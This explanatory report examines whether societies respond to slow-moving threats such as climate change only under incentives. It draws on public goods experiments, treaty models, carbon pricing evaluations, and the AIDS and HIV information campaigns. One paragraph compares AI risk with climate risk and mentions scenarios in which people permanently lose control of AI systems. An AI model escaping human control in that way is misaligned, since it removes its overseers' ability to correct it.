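# Do people change only when incentives force them to? Evidence on collective responses to slow-moving existential threats

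## What the claim means and the terms needed to test it

Economists, officials and campaigners often say that people change only when incentives force them to. The claim matters most for slow-moving existential threats. These are dangers to a whole society, or to humanity, whose harm is delayed, uncertain and possibly irreversible. Climate change is the usual example, and some people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) put it in the same class. If the claim is true, warning people about such a danger achieves nothing until a government taxes, fines or forbids the behavior that causes it.

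There are four main positions on what makes people respond to slow-moving threats. The incentive position is that people and governments change course only when a price, penalty or reward makes changing the better option for them. The information position is that facts, warnings and arguments can be enough on their own. The disaster position is that societies act on a danger only after it has done sudden, visible harm. The expectation position is that people will make sacrifices for the common good if they believe enough others will too. Someone can hold two of these at once, for instance by believing that voters respond to disasters and companies to fines. But we can't conclude much from the evidence until we define "incentive", which people use in at least three ways.

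### Three readings of the claim

The broadest use of "incentive" comes from popular economics. Steven Landsburg summarized most of economics as "People respond to incentives", and Tyler Cowen defined an incentive as "anything that motivates human behavior". McCaffrey (2014), in *Incentives and the Economic Point of View*, objected that such definitions make the word redundant, since an incentive becomes another name for whatever a person is trying to achieve. Under such a definition, no behaviour could count against the claim. A man who gives up flying after a lecture on sea-level rise has responded to an incentive, his wish to spare his grandchildren. A woman who hears the same lecture and still flies has also responded to an incentive, as has a neighbour who gives up flying because of a tax.

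Amartya Sen called the same manoeuvre "definitional egoism". In *Rational Fools* (1977), he described an economist who sees a person choose x over y, declares that the person prefers x, and then defines the person's utility as a number that is higher for whatever the person prefers. Egoists and altruists alike then appear to maximise their own utility, so long as their choices are consistent. Sen allowed that the approach is not quite empty, because a person who picks x today and y tomorrow violates it. But it requires only consistency, which has no bearing on whether a tax changes people's behaviour more than a warning does.

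Feinberg (1978) pointed out in *Psychological Egoism* that every voluntary act springs from the agent's own motive by definition, so nothing follows about whether that motive is selfish. He used a story, perhaps apocryphal, in which Abraham Lincoln stops a coach to pull some piglets out of the mud and then insists that he acted selfishly, for his own peace of mind. Feinberg replied that the rescue could not have brought Lincoln peace of mind unless he already cared about the pigs.

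A narrower use of "incentive" makes the claim testable. *Incentives and praise compared* (Grant, 2019) distinguishes telling someone to eat apples because they are healthy, which gives a reason, from promising a dollar for every apple, which offers an incentive. Grant's earlier book, *Strings Attached*, sets stricter conditions, which a Cato Institute review lists: the benefit is neither a natural result of the act nor deserved pay, it prompts one particular response, and someone designed it to make a person choose differently. The reviewer complained that this rules out ordinary wages. It also leaves out threats, which governments often use against large dangers. To include them, an incentive can be defined somewhat more widely as a material cost or reward that someone else attaches to an action, such as a tax, payment, fine, law or trade restriction. Information consists of facts, warnings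 or arguments that change what people believe without changing the costs and rewards they face.

If "incentives" means material incentives, the claim can be shown to be false. A researcher can send a leaflet to some households, a payment to others and nothing to the rest, and compare what they do. If the leaflet alone changes behavior, the claim is false as stated, because it includes the word "only". The weaker claim that payments change behavior more than leaflets do might still be true, and much of the dispute is about that.

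When people make this claim about a whole society, they usually mean that it changes only in a crisis. Jean Monnet, one of the founders of European integration, held that people accept change only out of necessity and see the necessity only in a crisis, a remark that Maastricht University's *Jean Monnet* gives in the original French. Techau (2012), writing on the Carnegie Endowment's *Strategic Europe* blog during Europe's economic crisis, described a related "sheer necessity" argument that leaders will eventually do painful and unpopular things because circumstances leave them only one sensible course. On this crisis reading, societies wait until the harm itself arrives, so nobody has to introduce an incentive.

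Monnet's remark makes two claims. The first, that people change when they see a need to, is nearly the same as the definitional reading. The second, that they see the need only in a crisis, is empirical, and a single society that acted in good time on a forecast would refute it. Historians have to define "crisis" before they test this claim, because otherwise a defender could call any successful warning a crisis.

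### When a warning reveals a private incentive

Information is harder to separate from incentive when people fear for their own lives than it is in the case of apples. In the United States in 2020, customers deserted shops and restaurants as COVID-19 spread. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson compared similar businesses in the same area that faced different local shutdown orders, to estimate how much of this the orders had caused. Consumer traffic fell by 60 percentage points overall, and legal restrictions explained only 7 of those points. The fall began before the orders did, and it tracked the number of COVID deaths in the county.

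Most of that change came without a legal penalty, which suggests that information mattered, but people who stayed at home were also looking after themselves. News of local deaths told them about a risk that a trip to a restaurant already carried, without changing the risk itself. That risk is a private incentive, meaning a gain or loss that follows from the act itself and falls on the person who acts. A fine for opening the restaurant is an external incentive, because someone else attaches it to the act. In this report, "incentive" without a qualifier means the external kind.

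The same people can respond to both kinds of incentive. In *Behavioral Responses to Epidemics in an Online Experiment*, participants faced a virtual disease and could protect themselves at a cost. They did so more often when protection cost less and when the reported prevalence of the disease was higher. Economists who study epidemics call the second response prevalence-elastic behaviour. The review *Social, mobility and contact networks in shaping health behaviours and infectious disease* gives the example of drug users, who are more willing to cut back on needle sharing when HIV infections rise.

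How far this carries over to a slow threat depends on whether people who hear the warning can protect themselves by acting alone. Someone who avoids a crowded bar lowers their own risk of infection, but a family that sells its car gets almost no extra protection from climate change. Vaccination is a mixed case because it protects both the person vaccinated and the people they would have infected. Sadique (2006), in *Individual freedom versus collective responsibility*, argued that free individual choice therefore does not guarantee the level of uptake that is best for society. The pandemic figures thus lend only modest support to the information position on slow threats. Better evidence would come from people who, because of information alone, give something up for a benefit that goes mostly to others.

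### A public good in numbers

Economists call a benefit of that sort a public good: everyone enjoys it, whether or not they helped to pay for it. They study it in the laboratory with a simple game. Four players receive 10 units of money each. Every player decides in private how much to keep and how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and shares it equally among all four, including anyone who put in nothing. A player's earnings are therefore

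earnings = 10 − own contribution + 0.5 × (total contributions of all four).

Each unit a player gives turns into 2 units for the group, of which 0.5 comes back to the giver. The giver is half a unit worse off, and the four players together are one unit better off. If each player either gives all 10 or keeps all 10, five outcomes are possible.

| Players who give 10 | Pot after doubling | Share per player | A giver ends with | A keeper ends with |
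|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 60 | 15 | 15 | 25 |
| 4 | 80 | 20 | 20 | – |

If all four players give their money, each ends with 20, twice what they would have if nobody gave. But a player who keeps the money while the other three give ends with 25. If nobody else gives, a player ends with 10 by keeping the money and 5 by giving it. Keeping the money therefore pays 5 more whatever the others do. A player who keeps it while the others give is free riding, which means enjoying the public good while leaving its cost to others.

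The game also shows the difference between an incentive and information. If a referee fines every keeper 6, a player facing three givers ends with 19 by keeping and 20 by giving, so giving is now better for both the player and the group. A talk about the benefits of cooperation, or news that the other groups have all given generously, changes none of the payoffs in the table. If players give more after the talk, something other than a material incentive moved them.

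Researchers have run versions of this game for decades. *Is intuition really cooperative* used the same ratios with 40 pence per player. The temptation to free ride remains with any multiplier above 1 and below the number of players. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, for example, gave each of four players 20 units and multiplied contributions by 1.6. Full cooperation paid 32 each, while a lone free rider took 44 and left the other three with 24 each.

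Theorists distinguish a strong free-rider hypothesis, that groups will voluntarily provide virtually nothing, from a weak one, that they will provide less than would be best for them. The strong version fits the evidence poorly. *Action Being Character*, citing earlier work, reports that players usually contribute an average of 40 to 60 per cent of what they hold. Giving tends to fade with repetition, however, and *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) calls the decline a lingering puzzle. In *Justine Effect*, an experiment with payoffs in Czech crowns, the average contribution fell from 10.98 crowns in the first round to 2.98 in the sixth. When players could penalise one another, it started at 11.06 and rose to 12.38.

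Neither side's view fits these two results perfectly. Penalties made no visible difference to how much people gave at the start, which is evidence against the strict material reading, but without penalties most of the giving had stopped by the sixth round. Players' expectations of one another may be part of the explanation. Many players are what *Sustaining cooperation in laboratory public goods experiments* (Chaudhuri, 2025) calls "conditional cooperators", people willing to contribute if enough others do. The stakes in all these games are small, and nobody's way of life depends on them. The basic game also contains no catastrophe. In versions with a threshold, the group loses nearly everything unless it pays enough, which changes what players stand to gain by contributing.

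### What makes a threat slow-moving

Players in the laboratory see the result of their choice within minutes. *Missing the Slow Train* (Olson, 2016) describes "Slow Problems", such as soil erosion, antibiotic resistance and climate change, in which small changes add up over decades or longer. Governments do not plan that far ahead. Olson noted that US political appointees stay in post for two years on average.

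Delay is the most obvious feature of such threats. According to Maloy's *Beyond Crisis and Emergency* (2024), carbon takes at least twenty years to have significant observable effects, and most of the effects take longer. This delay leaves people with little feedback. A government that cut emissions today would see almost no change in the weather before it left office, and the damage it did see would be largely caused by earlier generations. The victims are spread across many countries and include people not yet born, so few of them can press for action. Uncertainty about causes and severity persists for years, and opponents of action can exploit it. Some of the harm may also be irreversible. Maloy cites a scientific consensus that changes to oceans and ice sheets will last for centuries to millennia.

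Olson traced the weak response partly to evolution. Following the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, he argued that human brains react best to threats that are intentional, immoral, imminent and instantaneous. This is a conjecture about how our ancestors lived, and the argument can do without it, since a perfectly clear-headed official with two years in the job would also have reason to leave a forty-year problem to a successor. More useful for comparison is an estimate that Olson took from David Rejeski of the Wilson Center, that changes slower than about 2 to 3 per cent a year tend to escape public notice. Deforestation, at about 1 per cent, falls below that line. American college tuition was rising by more than 6 per cent and made headlines. (Why attention fades again even after a disaster is a separate question.)

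Slow threats pose a problem for anyone who takes comfort in the crisis reading. Maloy defines an emergency as something that begins suddenly and a crisis as something that reaches a turning point and then resolves for better or worse, and argues that climate change is neither. If that is right, a society that waits for a turning point may never reach one. By the time the damage is bad enough to convince people to act, decades of further damage are already on the way.

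AI fits this description only in part. Uncertainty is at least as great as it is for the climate, because AI risk has no settled theory comparable to the physics of greenhouse gases. Irreversibility fits the worst scenarios, in which people permanently lose control of AI systems, but not more ordinary harms such as fraud. Delay fits poorly, because the most capable models change markedly within months, far above Rejeski's threshold, and serious harm could come within a single term of office. People also get some feedback, because AI systems fail in public, although a run of small accidents may be a poor guide to a large one. A fairly small number of companies build the most advanced systems, whereas billions of people burn fossil fuels, so a regulator has fewer parties to deal with, but each has a great deal to lose. Lessons from climate policy may mislead in both directions, because the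 public could notice AI sooner than it noticed warming, and governments could have much less time to respond.

### Effect size and publication bias

Trials of leaflets, payments and social pressure measure different outcomes, from kilowatt-hours to votes, so researchers convert the results to a common scale. They usually use Cohen's d, an effect size equal to the difference between the averages of the treated and untreated groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If households use an average of 30 kilowatt-hours a day with a standard deviation of 10, and a letter lowers the average to 28, d is 0.2. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested treating 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. An effect of 0.2 is hard to see in any one household, but it may still be worthwhile if a letter costs little and goes to millions.

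Averages of published effects tend to be too high because journals publish positive results more readily than null ones, and researchers often don't submit null results. This publication bias is worst where trials are small. If many teams test a letter whose true effect is 0.2, with 50 people in each group, chance will scatter their estimates widely. A trial of that size reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance only if it finds an effect of about 0.4 or more. If journals publish only the significant results, a reader who averages them will conclude that the letter works more than twice as well as it does.

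## The case that only prices and penalties change conduct

In their best argument, people who defend the incentive position assume that everyone already understands the danger. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that if the members of a large group are rational and self-interested, they will do nothing for their common interest unless someone coerces them or offers each of them a separate reward for helping. He thought this would hold even if they all agreed on the goal and on how to reach it. He was disputing a view then common across the social sciences, that a group with a shared interest will act on it much as one person acts on a private interest.

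Suppose a campaign for cleaner air asks each of a city's 100,000 residents for 50, and its success would be worth 1,000 to each of them. If they all pay and the campaign succeeds, each is 950 better off. But one resident's payment might raise the chance of success by only one in 100,000, so her 50 buys an expected gain of 0.01. If a scientist then convinced the whole city that the smog was twice as harmful as people had thought, the resident's expected gain would rise to 0.02, and she would still have no selfish reason to pay.

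Mancur Olson applied this to organisations that seem to depend on shared purpose. He concluded that most labor unions need some form of compulsory membership to survive, and that large pressure groups attract members through their other activities rather than their success in lobbying. He made an exception for small groups, whose members may contribute voluntarily, though usually less than would be best for them, and with the biggest member bearing a disproportionate share of the cost.

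The political scientist Elinor Ostrom noted that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Giving in public goods games shows that the thesis is too strong as a description of people in general. Olson did allow that altruistic or irrational people might serve a common interest, but he thought this usually had no practical importance. Logic alone can't settle that claim about how people behave. It may be truer of governments, which answer to their own citizens, than of individuals.

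### A treaty among 100 countries

A government can coerce its own people by taxing them, but no authority can do the same to governments. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied treaties that hold without a world government because no member gains by leaving. He found that these self-enforcing treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource they are meant to protect.

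A small example shows why. There are 100 identical countries, and each decides whether to cut its emissions. Cutting costs a country 10. Each cut is worth 3 to every country, including the one that makes it. A country therefore receives

payoff = 3 × (number of countries that cut) − 10 if it cuts its own emissions.

A country that cuts alone gains 3 and loses 10, for a net result of −7, so without a treaty no country cuts and each gets 0. If all 100 countries cut, each gains 300 and loses 10, for a net result of 290.

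Suppose some countries form a coalition that does whatever is best for its members jointly. With three members, each would get 9 − 10 = −1 by cutting, so they don't cut. With four, each gets 12 − 10 = 2, so they do. A coalition therefore needs at least four members to be worth forming.

| Members of the coalition | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member who leaves would get |
|---|---|---|---|
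| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 12 |
| 20 | 50 | 60 | 57 |
| 100 | 290 | – | 297 |

If one of four members leaves, the other three stop cutting because it no longer benefits them. The leaver's payoff falls from 2 to 0, so the coalition of four is stable. If one of five leaves, the remaining four keep cutting. The leaver saves the cost of 10 and loses the 3 it gained from its own cut, so its payoff rises from 5 to 12. Every member of any larger coalition, including one of the whole world, would gain the same 7 by leaving.

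The five countries could threaten to abandon the treaty if any of them left, but a threat keeps a member in only if the others would want to carry it out. After one country left, the remaining four would get 2 each by continuing and 0 by stopping, so they would continue.

The stable treaty produces a total gain of 4 × 2 + 96 × 12 = 1,160. Full cooperation would have produced 29,000, so the treaty achieves 4 per cent of the possible gain. Every member would rather be one of the outsiders, who get 12 without paying for anything. Better information doesn't help, because all 100 governments already know every number in the table.

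Lecture slides on Barrett's work from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) give the general rule that the stable coalition is the smallest whole number greater than the cost of a cut divided by its benefit to one country. Here 10 divided by 3 is 3.33, so the coalition has four members. In this model, large treaties form when there is little to gain from them. If each cut were worth only 0.12 to every country, the stable coalition would have 84 members, but full cooperation would be worth just 2 to each country. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, used a game of this kind to prove Mancur Olson's conjecture that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation. He added that what counts as small depends on the problem and can range from fewer than three countries to 200 or more.

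The result is less bleak under some other assumptions. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, reports that at most three countries join in a standard version of the model, but that more may join when countries can also invest in green technology. The members can then offer a short agreement if the coalition is small and a long one if it is large. A short agreement discourages investment and leaves everyone worse off, which makes staying outside less attractive. Countries also deal with one another year after year, while in the example above they choose only once. If they care enough about the future, full cooperation can last under a rule that everyone stops cutting emissions as soon as one country cheats. But this punishment also hurts the countries that impose it, so they would be tempted to forgive the cheat and start again.

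### A club that charges outsiders

A country gets 290 by staying and 297 by leaving, so the 99 remaining members could make leaving the worse choice with any penalty above 7. They must also be willing to impose it, which is why the economist William Nordhaus looked to trade. His paper *Climate Clubs* (2015) proposed a club whose members each keep a carbon price of at least an agreed level and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. A small tariff can benefit the country that imposes it while hurting the exporter, so members would be willing to carry out the threat.

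Nordhaus preferred a tariff on all goods to one based on the carbon used to make them. Carbon tariffs would have little effect on some of the largest sources of emissions. The United States, for instance, exports less than 1 per cent of the electricity it generates, so a foreign tariff on the carbon in that electricity would put almost no pressure on its coal plants.

He illustrated the effect with American figures, assuming that the other rich countries had joined and that the agreed carbon price was $25 a ton. The amounts are in billions of dollars a year.

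| | US joins | US stays out | Net gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| Tariff of 4 per cent | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Without a tariff, the United States does better by staying out of the club and letting other countries cut emissions. It would spend 11.9 on its own cuts as a member and only 0.3 as an outsider, while staying out would reduce its benefit from lower climate damage only from 10.7 to 7.3. With the tariff, an outsider loses 15.6 through trade and a member gains 36.7, because members may tax imports from countries still outside. Most of the incentive to join therefore comes from the right to tax outsiders' imports, and that right is worth less as the club grows.

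Nordhaus then ran a model of 15 regions with 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. No region joined the club when the tariff was zero. A low tariff was enough to bring the world to a carbon price of $25, and a 5 per cent tariff almost brought it to $50. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10 per cent tariff. Many countries preferred to pay the tariff, and a club with few members could do them little harm.

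These results depend on Nordhaus's assumption that governments pursue national income, so they aren't evidence that governments do. He said that he was leaving aside ideology, short-sightedness and concern for the rest of the world. He also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate with tariffs of their own, and proposed changing trade law to forbid it. If they did retaliate, the gain of 36.7 could shrink or disappear.

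History gives the idea some support. Nordhaus cites Barrett's review of existing treaties, which found that very few got countries to do much more for a global public good than they would have done anyway. Those few included penalties unrelated to the problem the treaty addressed. *Earth stewardship* gives the example of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and was backed by a threat to restrict trade with countries that didn't join. The main climate treaties have no such threat. In Foreign Affairs' *How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords* (2020), Nordhaus complained that the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement both relied on voluntary arrangements, which invite free riding.

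### What carbon prices have achieved

Governments have set carbon prices in more than 70 places, by taxing emissions or by making firms hold tradable permits for them. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) combined 80 evaluations of 21 of these schemes. On average, emissions fell 10.4 per cent below what they would otherwise have been. The researchers found signs of publication bias, and when they kept only the roughly 30 per cent of estimates with enough statistical power, the average reduction was 6.8 per cent. At least 17 of the schemes had a statistically significant effect.

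This is good evidence that prices change behavior, and most of the prices were low. But higher prices did not go with larger cuts across schemes, as they should have if the size of the incentive were what mattered. China's pilot schemes charged less than $8 a ton on average and cut emissions by 13.1 per cent. The European Union's scheme averaged $20 and cut them by 7.3 per cent, and British Columbia's tax averaged $18 and cut them by 5.4 per cent. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues think that cutting emissions is probably cheaper in China, which would fit the incentive position. They also suggest that even a low price can signal to firms that the government is serious about climate policy, in which case firms would be responding to information as well as cost. Some of the studies they reviewed found that a rise in a carbon tax cuts fuel use more than an equal rise in the market price, although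 a driver who cared only about cost would respond to both in the same way.

Raising a price can still reduce consumption. Earlier meta-analyses of fuel prices found that a 1 per cent increase cuts consumption by 0.31 to 0.85 per cent in the long run. The comparison across carbon pricing schemes doesn't separate the effect of price from other differences between countries, and prices within each scheme have changed too little to reveal much. Fewer than ten studies cover schemes whose price averaged more than $30 a ton, so nobody can say with much confidence what a high carbon price would do.

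A study that compares prices with other policies is a better test of whether only prices and penalties change conduct. In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024) looked for sudden, large falls in sector emissions in 41 countries, relative to comparison countries, and then checked which of about 1,500 policies were introduced or tightened around the same time. They found 69 large falls, averaging 19.4 per cent, and matched 63 of them to at least one policy.

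Taxation, a category that included permit trading, was the only instrument that did about as well alone as in combination, or better, in every sector. Bans and phase-outs in the buildings sector coincided with a fall in emissions of about 32 per cent when governments combined them with other policies and about 13 per cent when they did not. Labels that tell buyers how much energy an appliance or car uses were the only pure information policy on the list, and they were linked to large falls only in combination with other policies. An advocate of incentives could cite this in support, but cuts in fossil fuel subsidies, which raise prices directly, never produced a large fall by themselves either. The method also can't detect falls below a threshold of somewhere between 4.5 and 13 per cent, and a cheap label might be worth having for a much smaller effect.

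The study supports penalties and payments in general more than prices in particular. In the electricity sector of developing economies, Stechemesser and colleagues found no large fall in emissions that they could match to pricing. Subsidies alone accounted for two thirds of the successes there, though there were few cases. According to the OECD's *What works groundbreaking evaluation on the effectiveness of climate policies* (2025), carbon pricing has disappointed in these economies partly because prices were too low. It is also hard to credit a single instrument when governments use several at once. Britain's power-sector emissions fell sharply in 2015 and 2016, after the government set a minimum carbon price, but it had also tightened air pollution standards, subsidised renewables and announced the end of coal power.

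All of these studies measure what happened after a government acted, but they don't explain why it acted. Nordhaus calculates that a purely self-interested country would set a carbon price equal to the worldwide damage from a ton of carbon dioxide multiplied by the country's share of world output. If the damage is $25 a ton, a country that produces 1 per cent of world output would choose a price of 25 cents. Sweden produces less than that, yet its carbon tax averaged $103 in the studies that Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues reviewed. No treaty penalty forced Sweden to do this. The tax raises revenue, which may partly explain it, but it is hard to explain fully without concern for the climate. The evidence for the incentive position is therefore much stronger for firms and drivers than for the governments that regulate them.

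### Seat belts before and after the law

Seat belts let us compare how the same drivers responded to warnings and to penalties. In the 1970s, British governments ran famous television campaigns urging people to wear seat belts, but most drivers still went without. In 1983 the law began to require belts in the front seat, with a fine for not wearing one, and the great majority of drivers soon complied. In the United States, belt use tends to be higher in states where the police may stop a car for that offence alone.

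Seat belt laws are some of the best evidence for the incentive position, because information about the danger had not been enough for most drivers, even though conditions favored it. A belt protects the person who wears it, so there was no free-rider problem, and the campaigns were about a risk to drivers' own lives. The fine was trivial next to that risk, which is a difficulty for the strict material reading, since a driver who carefully weighed the consequences would already have worn a belt. The law may have worked partly because a fine is more immediate than a crash, and partly because it led people to expect that everyone else would now wear a belt.

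### When a fine displaces a moral motive

The main objection to relying on incentives is that they may destroy other reasons for doing the right thing. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents collected their children late. When some centres introduced a small fine for lateness, more parents came late, and they continued to do so after the centres dropped the fine. The usual explanation is that parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine let them treat the extra time as something they could buy.

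If this happened often, it would be a serious problem for climate policy. Imagine 100 households, 40 of which save energy because they think it is right. A small tax leads 10 of the other 60 to save energy too, but 15 of the original 40 stop because they decide that paying the tax settles their obligation. The number of households saving energy falls from 40 to 35, and repealing the tax might not bring the 15 back.

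A few day-care centres in one city can't show how common this is. Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polania-Reyes reviewed the experiments and found that incentives often weaken moral motives but sometimes strengthen them. People seem more likely to lose these motives when a payment suggests that the authority distrusts them, or when it makes a moral question look like a purchase. A penalty can strengthen them when people see it as a fair way to stop others from taking advantage of them. That may be why players in the Czech experiment kept giving when they could penalise one another.

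Something similar could happen between countries. In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, the legal scholars Scott and Stephan cite evidence from private contracts that the threat of outside punishment may crowd out the parties' own efforts to keep an agreement going. They explore whether too much coercion could have the same effect on the parties to treaties. A government that joined a climate club only to escape a tariff might do the minimum and leave as soon as the tariff ended.

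For carbon prices, the objection is weaker than it first appears. The average cut of 6.8 per cent is a net figure, so it already includes any rise in emissions from people who stopped saving energy because they were now paying for their emissions. Many schemes also apply mainly to power companies and factories, which probably had less moral motive to lose than parents did. But the figure doesn't cover what happens after a government repeals a price, and the parents in Haifa kept coming late after the fine ended. Australia's abolition of its carbon tax in 2014, two years after introducing it, could have provided a test, but all the evaluations of that tax that Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues found had a high risk of bias.

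## The case that information can be enough

British television campaigns persuaded few drivers to wear seat belts, even though the drivers' own lives were at risk, but other warnings about personal danger have worked much better. The argument that information can be enough relies on cases in which many people changed their behavior, sometimes giving up pleasures or income, before any government paid or compelled them. The best documented cases concern AIDS in San Francisco, HIV in Kenyan schools, cigarettes in the United States after 1964, and the first months of COVID-19.

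### Gay men in San Francisco

In the early 1980s, gay men in San Francisco learned that an incurable disease was spreading among them, probably through sex. McKusick, Horstman and Coates (1985) surveyed 655 of them in November 1983 for *AIDS and sexual behavior reported by gay men in San Francisco*, asking about the previous month and the same month a year earlier. The city did not order its bathhouses to close until October 1984, so the closure order can't explain what the men reported.

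Men who were single or in open relationships reported substantial reductions in high-risk sex. They did not replace it with more low-risk sex, so they had given something up. But men recruited because they went to bathhouses still went about as often as before and had about as many partners there.

A later survey had a better sample. *Self-Reported Behavioral Change Among Gay and Bisexual Men*, from the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC), describes telephone interviews with 500 randomly chosen men in August 1984 and with 301 of them again in April 1985. The share who were celibate or monogamous, or who limited unsafe practices to a steady partner, rose from 69 to 81 per cent. The bathhouse order and an advertising campaign in gay newspapers both came between the two interviews. The CDC warned that the change couldn't be credited to any one source of information about AIDS, because men were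 hearing about it from so many.

These figures depend on what men told interviewers, and someone who has just learned that a practice is dangerous may be reluctant to admit to it. Disease records avoid that problem. Rates of rectal and throat gonorrhoea among men in Manhattan fell by 59 per cent between 1980 and 1983, according to another CDC report. That was a different city, but gay men there were hearing much the same news.

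HIV infections also levelled off. *The San Francisco Men's Health Study* (1987) followed 1,034 single men from the part of the city where the epidemic was worst. Among the gay and bisexual men, the share with the virus rose from about 23 per cent in late 1982 to 49 per cent in late 1984, then stayed at about 50 per cent for 18 months. Half the men were still uninfected, and each new partner was now more likely to carry the virus than before, so unchanged behaviour should have produced many more infections. The plateau would be weaker evidence of changed behaviour if the men who remained uninfected had always been the cautious ones, or if deaths among the infected offset new cases.

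It is less clear what kind of information persuaded the men. McKusick and colleagues found that men's knowledge of the health guidelines was unrelated to their behavior, perhaps partly because nearly all of them knew the guidelines, which left little difference to measure. Men who knew someone in the advanced stages of AIDS did behave differently. This partly supports the disaster position, since men with dying friends had already seen the harm. For many, the warning also came too late. In one group of patients at a city clinic, the share with antibodies to the virus rose from 4.5 per cent in 1978 to 73.1 per cent in 1985.

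### A 40-minute lesson in Kenya

San Francisco had no control group, so nobody can say what the men would have done without the news. The economist Pascaline Dupas solved this problem in a study of 328 Kenyan primary schools by giving information to some and not to others (*Do Teenagers Respond to HIV Risk Information*, 2011). Pupils in the final year were 15 on average. In 2004, a visitor from a charity gave a single 40-minute session in 71 of the schools, chosen at random. The visitor showed a ten-minute cartoon about "sugar daddies", older men who offer girls money and gifts, and led a discussion. The visitor also wrote HIV rates in a nearby city, by age and sex, on the blackboard. The rates were 4 per cent for boys aged 15 to 19, 28 per cent for men in their late twenties and 32 per cent for men in their thirties. Only 29 per cent of the girls had known that older men were more likely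 to have HIV.

Too few pupils had HIV for Dupas to compare infections, so she used pregnancy as a sign of unprotected sex. In schools without the session, 5.4 per cent of girls had become pregnant or had a child within a year. The session lowered this by 1.5 percentage points, or 28 per cent, but the result is significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser test than the usual 5 per cent. Pregnancies by men more than five years older fell by about 62 per cent, while pregnancies by younger partners hardly changed. Dupas knew the partner's age for only 134 pregnancies, and the margin of error for the 62 per cent fall runs from 29 to 92 per cent.

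Girls had a financial incentive to ignore the information. In 70 per cent of pregnancies at schools without the session, the man had been giving the girl regular cash beforehand. Girls who turned such men down gave up income because of figures they had seen on a blackboard. They were still weighing benefits against risks, but they now knew more about the risks. The session mainly prevented pregnancies outside marriage, and Dupas infers that girls became more willing to refuse an older man unless he could offer enough support to make up for the risk.

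In the same trial, teachers at half of the 328 schools received training in the national HIV curriculum, which urged abstinence until marriage. Their pupils learned more about HIV, but the girls were just as likely to become pregnant as those in the other schools. One explanation is that the curriculum presented all sex outside marriage as equally dangerous, whereas the blackboard figures showed girls a safer choice that they were willing to make.

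The session differed from the curriculum in other ways too. An outsider gave it, and the cartoon portrayed older men as predators without mentioning HIV, so the cartoon might have put girls off older men even without any figures. Dupas argues convincingly that greater fear of HIV in general could not explain why girls avoided older men in particular, but the cartoon still might.

*The messenger matters* (Angrist and Anabwani, 2026) tested nearly the same lesson in 343 schools in Botswana, with about 42,000 students. Teachers gave the lesson in some schools, and young adults, about 20 years younger on average, gave it in others. Pregnancies fell by 40 per cent where young adults taught the lesson and did not detectably change where teachers did. Angrist and Anabwani conclude that teachers changed girls' beliefs but not their behaviour. However, the share of girls who could name the riskiest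 age group rose by 44 percentage points with young adults and only 17 with teachers, apparently because many teachers never gave the lesson. Some of the difference in pregnancies may therefore come from how many girls heard the message rather than who delivered it.

The Botswana results also looked less clear at first. Evidence Action, a charity that helped to plan the programme, reports in *Ambiguous results and clear decision-making* that one measure of pregnancy had fallen in the preliminary results of 2016, but that visual checks suggested a slight rise in one of the two groups that received the lesson. The government and its partners had agreed in advance to expand the programme only if the results were clearly positive, so they did not expand it in that form. Angrist co-founded the organisation that ran the lessons, which is another reason to want an independent trial before relying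 on the 40 per cent.

### Cigarettes after 1964

Americans smoked a record 523 billion cigarettes in 1963, despite higher prices and what the Washington Post called the "cancer scare", according to The Pump Handle's *Public Health Classic Surgeon General's 1964 Report on Smoking and Health* (2012). In January 1964, Surgeon General Luther Terry released a report that blamed smoking for a 70 per cent higher death rate among smokers. The National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health* explains that he chose a Saturday to limit the effect on the stock market and get into the Sunday papers. The share of Americans who smoke fell from 42 per cent that year to 18 per cent 50 years later, according to Harvard Health's *Surgeon General's 1964 report*.

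Information can't explain all of a 50-year fall in smoking. A timeline in The Spokesman-Review (2024) lists compulsory warnings on packets in 1966, a ban on broadcast cigarette advertising in 1971 and the first state law on separate smoking areas in 1975. States were also raising cigarette taxes. Changes soon after each piece of news are therefore more useful evidence. *Changes in the Smoking-and-Health Environment*, a chapter of the Surgeon General's 1989 report, reviews studies of these changes. Most found that cigarette consumption fell by about 3 to 8 per cent in the year of a major event such as Terry's report. Many of the researchers thought that smokers soon returned to their old habits, though others found a lasting fall.

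Publicity was more intense between 1967 and 1970, when American broadcasters that carried cigarette advertisements also had to give time to anti-smoking messages. Consumption fell every year in that period. Estimates of how much the messages reduced consumption range from nothing to 14 per cent. When the advertising ban took effect in 1971, broadcasters no longer had to donate the time. One study estimated that cigarette advertisements had raised consumption by 95 cigarettes per adult a year and that the anti-smoking messages had lowered it by 531. If so, the ban increased smoking, because losing the messages had a larger effect than losing the advertisements. Other analysts found that the ban reduced smoking slightly.

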